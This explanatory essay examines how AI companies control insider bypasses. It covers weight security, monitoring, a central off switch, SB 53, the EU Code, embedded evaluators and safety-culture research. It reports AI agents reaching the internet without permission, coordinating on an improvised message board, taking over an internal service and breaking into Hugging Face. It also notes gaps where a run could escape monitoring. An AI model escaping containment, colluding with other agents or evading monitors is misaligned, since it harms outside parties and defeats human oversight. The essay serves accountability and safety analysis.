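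Anthropic introduced its stricter "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The measures included two-person approval for access to the model's weights. Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered threats from "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

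The standard therefore covered a salesperson who tried to steal the weights, but not the engineers best placed to do it. Those engineers still needed a second person's agreement, but Anthropic didn't claim that its controls as a whole would stop them. The standard appears to fall short of RAND's level 3 on insiders, though it is more candid than a general promise of strong security.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists similar protections. The company encrypts its weights, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors its systems for unusual activity. Outside firms audit its security against general industry standards. However, OpenAI writes only that granting access to unreleased models through an interface "may be monitored and logged", which doesn't commit it to logging this every time.

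RAND's levels measure how well a company can prevent theft, so a company could reach level 3 and still let 200 people change what its chatbot tells the public. Most bypasses don't involve theft. Redwood's hypothetical employee runs the model without safeguards on the company's own machines, and Dana only edits a prompt.

OpenAI's changes to research access in August 2026 are more relevant to unauthorised use. The company made them after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes isolating research jobs more strictly, removing shared services that might be vulnerable, and reducing standing privileges. OpenAI meant these measures to contain models, but cutting standing privileges restricts engineers too.

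OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every other use of models with tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. A team in a hurry would save time and money by leaving the monitor off, so it matters whether individual teams are able to do that.

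The August announcement included a rule for emergencies. If the monitor detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams. If they couldn't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were "expected to pause the activity".

The rule seems to have failed in the first publicly known case where it applied. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. A person began looking at the monitor's alert within three minutes, but the job continued for hours. The staff on duty may have had good reasons for not pausing it, but expecting people to pause a job clearly does not guarantee that it stops.

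OpenAI has since built a central off switch, which it describes in *Control Room*. The switch connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI is working to remove the delay, which comes from the stored results of a permission check. The infrastructure that runs the model enforces the stop, so it works even if a researcher didn't build a stop button into their own program. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop producing output.

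This is a good enforced control, but it only works once someone has noticed a problem. It could also miss a run that never passed through the central system, such as one started by an employee who copied the weights to other machines and loaded them with different software. That is a reason to combine it with multi-party approval for access to weights.

OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex for everyday work to turn on Auto-Review. It assesses potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user, so a careless user can be the last safeguard.

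Google's launch check is the best-documented control on ordinary software. xAI has made the most explicit promise about prompts, that review is mandatory, but outsiders can't verify it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies' internal use of their own AI models. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders, and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

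The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers.

The law doesn't require a second signature or specify who must approve a model. But a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives some force to otherwise voluntary promises, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to word them vaguely, for example by writing "may be logged" instead of "is logged".

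Under California's SB 53, companies would not have to report most bypasses to the state. For example, they would not have to report an engineer's secret prompt edit that embarrassed the company and was caught within hours. The law generally gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

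The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about insiders. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to it.

Signatories to the Code must defend against insiders as well as other threats. The Code calls for background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, and for limiting that access to people who need it. OpenAI's list of insider measures follows the Code closely, including on isolating models so that they can't act as insiders themselves.

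Europe's reporting rules also cover more security failures. Under the Code, a company must send an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. This rule probably wouldn't have covered the two edits to Grok's prompt either, since they involved no stolen weights or known serious harm.

The gap is understandable, because a regulator would learn very little from most reports of skipped code reviews. But it means neither law will produce the bypass rate outsiders would need to judge the risk. A yearly count of unapproved production changes, and of how many affected a model's behaviour, would be more useful for this than any incident report.

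### The White House Accord

The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Microsoft is not among them. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

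The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts in December may have to judge a company by its own policies, which mostly cover launches.

The January standards could make a bigger difference than the teams or the auditors. In financial auditing, internal controls cover routine matters such as who can create a payment and who has to approve it. If the AI standards similarly cover who can change live prompts, filter settings and agent permissions, and who has to approve those changes, they could address the changes a lone engineer is most likely to make. If they cover only the launch of new models, they will mostly repeat what the companies already publish.

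### What outside assessors could check

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks from internal deployment, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, would benefit if companies let evaluators work inside them, but the argument is sound, because questioning a chatbot can't show whether anyone reviewed the last change to its prompt.

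In October 2026 Anthropic began giving evaluators from METR what it calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

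METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

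METR has publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they now rely on METR as well as Anthropic.

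Some critics don't think that is much of an improvement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Some METR staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, especially the unflattering ones.

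OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a specific task.

Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including during internal deployment (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's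 role to contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

The fourth assessor is the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December 2026. Transluce accepts no payment. It can ask for more access and will report any requests OpenAI refuses. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about such models, but the full report, which goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, will include them.

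With this kind of access, outside reviewers in 2026 found gaps in companies' internal monitoring that the companies had missed or not disclosed. But most of OpenAI's announced assessments examine what models do, and none is mainly meant to find out whether an engineer or manager can deploy a change without approval.

Apollo's terms could also make a bypass hard to report. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm it. The rule protects the company from gossip, but a bypass can come to light through gossip, as the test in India did.

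An assessor with good access could check with fairly little work whether changes are being approved. They could draw 300 random changes to live prompts, filters and permissions, and check that someone had read and approved each one. If all 300 passed, the assessor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such changes lacked genuine approval. The sample would have to come from the production systems' own logs, because a list of approved changes would omit any that nobody submitted for approval.

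The assessor could then warn only the head of security and ask an ordinary engineer to try to put a harmless, unapproved edit into the live prompt. This test would take an afternoon and would show whether the company's software enforces the rule or merely records it.

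## Whether culture prevents it

If an assessor's harmless edit reaches the live prompt without approval, only the engineers' own judgement keeps dangerous edits out. Even strict software leaves some decisions to people. An administrator has to leave the merge rule on, and a colleague who notices an odd edit has to mention it.

xAI partly blamed culture for the first edit to Grok's prompt, saying that the employee had not yet absorbed the company's. That treats the bypass as a newcomer's mistake. Research on oil workers suggests that skilled, confident employees may be more of a problem.

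### Why good workers bend rules

In the mid-1990s, researchers asked 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea oil and gas installations about their work and how often they broke its rules. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues) reports that four factors explained 64% of the variation in rule-breaking. People broke more rules if they expected to have to bend them to get the work done, felt able to do the job without them, saw opportunities for short cuts, or had to improvise because of poor planning. A rival model based on supervision and punishment explained 20%, and adding it to the first model raised the share explained by about five percentage points.

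These figures come from workers' own reports. The first factor is also close to what it is meant to predict, since people who often bend rules will expect to do it again. Hudson and colleagues think supervision and penalties predicted little because the Shell companies in the study had already dealt with problems in those areas. This suggests that harsher penalties would have added little there, but it doesn't show that a company could safely have none.

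Many engineers at AI companies probably have the second factor, which the researchers call "powerfulness", and training may even increase it. Hudson and colleagues suspect that managers have more of it than anyone else, which fits the view that managers do much of the bypassing.

A clean record isn't very reassuring either, because in another offshore survey about a third of respondents had not broken rules recently but would have had no great difficulty doing so.

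Some evidence that rule-breaking causes accidents comes from the psychologist James Reason. In his analysis of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, five of the seven human actions that led directly to the accident deliberately broke written rules. He and his colleagues also surveyed 1,656 drivers. Those who reported more deliberate violations tended to have more accidents, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and how much people drove. A tendency to make honest errors did not predict accidents.

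Hudson and colleagues explain this by noting that people who break a rule usually assume everyone else is following the rules. An engineer who skips review may be relying on the automated tests to catch any problem. If a colleague has switched off those tests, two fairly small lapses can together cause a serious failure.

Most violations do no harm, which helps explain how they become routine. *Meeting Expectations* (Hudson, Vuijk and colleagues, 2008) cites research on American airline cockpits in which intentional rule-breaking made up 54% of all errors, but only 2% of those violations had consequences. An engineer who has skipped review twenty times without trouble has some reason to think review is pointless. According to the Government of Alberta's *When good workers ignore the rules*, rule-breaking can also spread through an organisation when colleagues don't correct each other.

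Hiring only obedient people isn't a good answer. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, most of the workers who followed the emergency instructions died, while others survived by disobeying them and jumping into the sea. An AI company similarly needs engineers who will shut down a dangerous chatbot without waiting for approval.

### What NASA's engineers learned to accept

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to describe how NASA staff came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster seals before the Challenger disaster. She found that they had followed NASA's rules, though people often use the phrase for a team that gradually stops following its rules.

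In January 1986, rubber seals in a booster rocket failed and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew. A presidential commission found that NASA had been flying with damaged seals for years. The night before the launch, managers had overruled a contractor's engineers, who were worried about the cold. Managers appeared to have knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan chose the case as an example of misconduct.

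Vaughan changed her mind in the thirteenth month of her research, after she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules (*Theorizing disaster*, 2004). For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters. At NASA, a constraint meant that an item needed an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review.

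Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and interviews of her own. Engineers repeatedly found damage after a flight, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew again, and when it came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting the next damage they found. Managers and engineers agreed on these decisions, and the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had written the risk assessments.

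NASA's reviews didn't interrupt the pattern. Engineers at the lowest level spent whole days arguing over thick packets of charts. By the time the matter reached the top, it took up two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts had disappeared. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organisation's structure obscured how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it.

This is one case, and official documents may make decisions look more orderly than they were. But Vaughan's conclusion is more credible because it contradicted the theory she started with, and because the documents were written before the accident, so hindsight hadn't shaped them.

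Vaughan's account suggests that an AI company's approved changes can also be unsafe. Counting bypasses would have revealed little wrong with the booster decisions she examined. Suppose a chatbot's safety filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and a reviewer approves a new version that blocks 98.5% because the difference is small. If every later version loses another half a percentage point, the tenth new version will block 94%, even though reviewers properly approved each one. Comparing each version with a fixed minimum, as well as with the previous version, would expose the decline.

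New employees may also notice problems that their colleagues no longer see. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study of hospitals, an interviewee describes a new clinician who was surprised by how loosely the hospital handled requests for blood. The clinician said that people there just accept it after a while. A company could ask recent hires which of its habits seem odd, before they get used to them.

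### Whether consequences help

The best-known evidence for penalties in IT comes from a 2006 study by the IT Process Institute, a small American research firm. According to Baseline, a business technology magazine, the institute surveyed 98 IT organisations and compared the controls they used with 25 measures of their performance in operations, security and audits.

Gene Kim, one of the principal investigators, summarised the results in SC Media's *Go from ‘visibly victimized’ to ‘silently competent’*. Every high performer, and no other organisation in the study, actively monitored its systems for unauthorised changes and had defined consequences for people who made them intentionally. High performers typically detected security breaches within minutes, while medium performers took hours and low performers took days. Breaches at high performers were also 84% less likely to cause a loss than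 those at low performers.

Such a perfect split would be unusual in a survey, and Baseline says more mildly that the middle group observed these distinguishing controls least. Some of the performance measures are also partly circular. Detecting more breaches with automated tools was one sign of high performance, and an organisation that monitors its systems for changes will naturally do so. Well-run organisations may also be better at everything, including writing down penalties.

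Kim also had a commercial interest in the result. *Prioritizing Processes and Controls for Effective and Measurable Security* (Kim, 2006) identifies Kim as a founder of the institute and the founder of Tripwire, a company whose software detects changes to computer systems.

The IT Process Institute later collected data on more than 330 organisations, and its *IT Controls Performance Benchmark* reports that 12 of the 53 controls analysed predicted 60% of the variation in performance. But the IIA Research Foundation's *Leveraging IT Controls to Improve IT Operating Performance* notes that the follow-up research did not examine how controls reduce risk. An organisation could therefore score well on performance and still release something dangerous.

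Although the threat of punishment predicted little in the North Sea study, that finding may be compatible with the institute's result because the two made different comparisons. The North Sea researchers compared individuals at companies that already enforced their rules, while the institute compared organisations with and without defined consequences. Having some penalty may matter even if making it harsher doesn't. A penalty also won't deter many people if the company never finds out about the change, so it makes sense that the two controls appeared together.

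### Honest mistakes and deliberate bypasses

Many software companies avoid blaming staff when something breaks. In a blameless incident review, staff try to learn why the mistake was easy to make and how to prevent it, and nobody faces punishment for describing what they did. People who fear for their jobs will leave things out, and the company may then fix the wrong problem.

Aviation has a similar idea called "just culture". SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, reproduces the European definition. Under it, organisations don't punish people for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but they don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. According to other guidance on SKYbrary, only a very small share of unsafe actions are deliberate, but a complete amnesty would lack credibility with the workforce. Reason thinks, in *Achieving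 a safe culture*, that people will report problems only if they understand the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. An engineer whose approved change broke the chatbot should be able to explain it without fear, while one who knowingly bypassed review should face consequences. A company can still hold a blameless review of a deliberate bypass to learn why it was possible, and handle discipline separately.

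The difficult cases involve people who break a rule on purpose for a good reason. Under just culture, managers can apply a substitution test by considering whether someone else with the same experience would probably have done the same thing. If a whole team files prompt edits as configuration to avoid a three-day wait, another engineer probably would have too, so punishing whoever gets caught would be unfair and would teach the others to hide the habit. The company should instead shorten the wait, close the loophole, and make clear that it will punish anyone who uses it after that.

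Somebody has to apply the test, however, and Dekker, in *Just culture*, questions whether there is a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. If there isn't, it matters a great deal who draws it. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, based on interviews and surveys at several airlines, found that pilots and managers saw the line differently. A manager who wanted a quick launch is a poor judge of whether the engineer who skipped a check was reckless.

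BP's refinery in Texas City shows how the idea can go wrong. After two major accidents in spring 2004, managers there introduced a policy called "Just Culture" and increased punishment to create a "culture of discipline". An explosion killed 15 people the following March. The policy had less than a year to change a workplace with deep problems, so its failure doesn't prove much. But Hudson and colleagues discuss the case in a 2008 paper and describe other signs that staff saw the approach as a system of punishment, such as its nickname among workers at one offshore site, "Seven ways to get yourself sacked".

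Their proposed replacement sets out consequences for line managers as well as for the person who broke the rule. Supervisors often know about violations and tolerate them because the work gets done. If an AI company adopted this policy, a manager who knew that a team was evading review would also face consequences, and so would have a reason to ask for a faster process instead of tolerating the evasion.

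### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for more than six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were undergoing routine tests, and the human decisions that mattered were whether to interrupt them and whom to tell. OpenAI's technical report on the incident does not attribute it to an engineer who bypassed approval.

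Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

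The decision on 27 June is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight, because staff who test hacking ability expect to see hacking, and the people on call may have thought the agents were still contained. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had by then found that agents could take over a service outside their test. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, called the failure to add monitoring at that point "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

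There is little evidence that this was normalisation of deviance. Nobody has shown that staff came to regard escapes as acceptable, and the events took weeks rather than years. The case resembles NASA in how information travelled, because people close to the tests knew important facts that were unknown to leaders who might have understood the pattern. Local staff had a lot of discretion, but apparently no clear rule for when to involve someone senior.

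In response, OpenAI plans a new protocol that will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also set out which teams must take part, who can pause a test and who can approve a restart. An on-call engineer would no longer have to decide alone whether to wake a senior colleague about something strange.

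OpenAI estimates that its newer automated monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The internal team's observation in May could have given the company over six weeks' warning. But escalation rules depend on people following them, and OpenAI's rule for pausing suspicious activity seems to have failed in September.

### Whether staff can object safely

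Escalation is harder when the problem is a decision by an employee's own manager. After the Challenger disaster, one engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure."

California's SB 53 protects AI employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, if they have reasonable cause. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

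A safety researcher who reports that managers skipped a review promised in the company's published framework should therefore be protected. A product engineer who objects to Dana's prompt edit might not be, because that engineer's job probably doesn't involve catastrophic risk and bad advice about doses falls far below the law's threshold. Other employment laws may help, but few engineers will want to research them before complaining about a colleague. SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and independent evaluators.

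Internal channels have a different weakness, because the person who receives a report may have approved the launch it concerns. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also had a say in launches. That arrangement works better for complaints about an engineer. SB 53 partly addresses this weakness by requiring the largest developers to share reports from their internal channels with directors at least quarterly.

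OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 tested how safe employees feel. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quoted the company on 1 October as saying that an investigation had confirmed the mishandling. OpenAI said the three had acted outside its established procedures and broken its trust.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter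 said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a real rule about confidential information, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of what they shared or with whom. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches unrelated to safety, which the company could disclose without revealing the confidential information itself.

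The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly, even if OpenAI was justified. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three researchers fear a "chilling" effect. They have an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. Outside assessors began work at OpenAI within weeks of the dismissals, and some of what they need to know about bypasses exists only in employees' memories. An employee who can't tell which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal may tell the next evaluator as little as possible.
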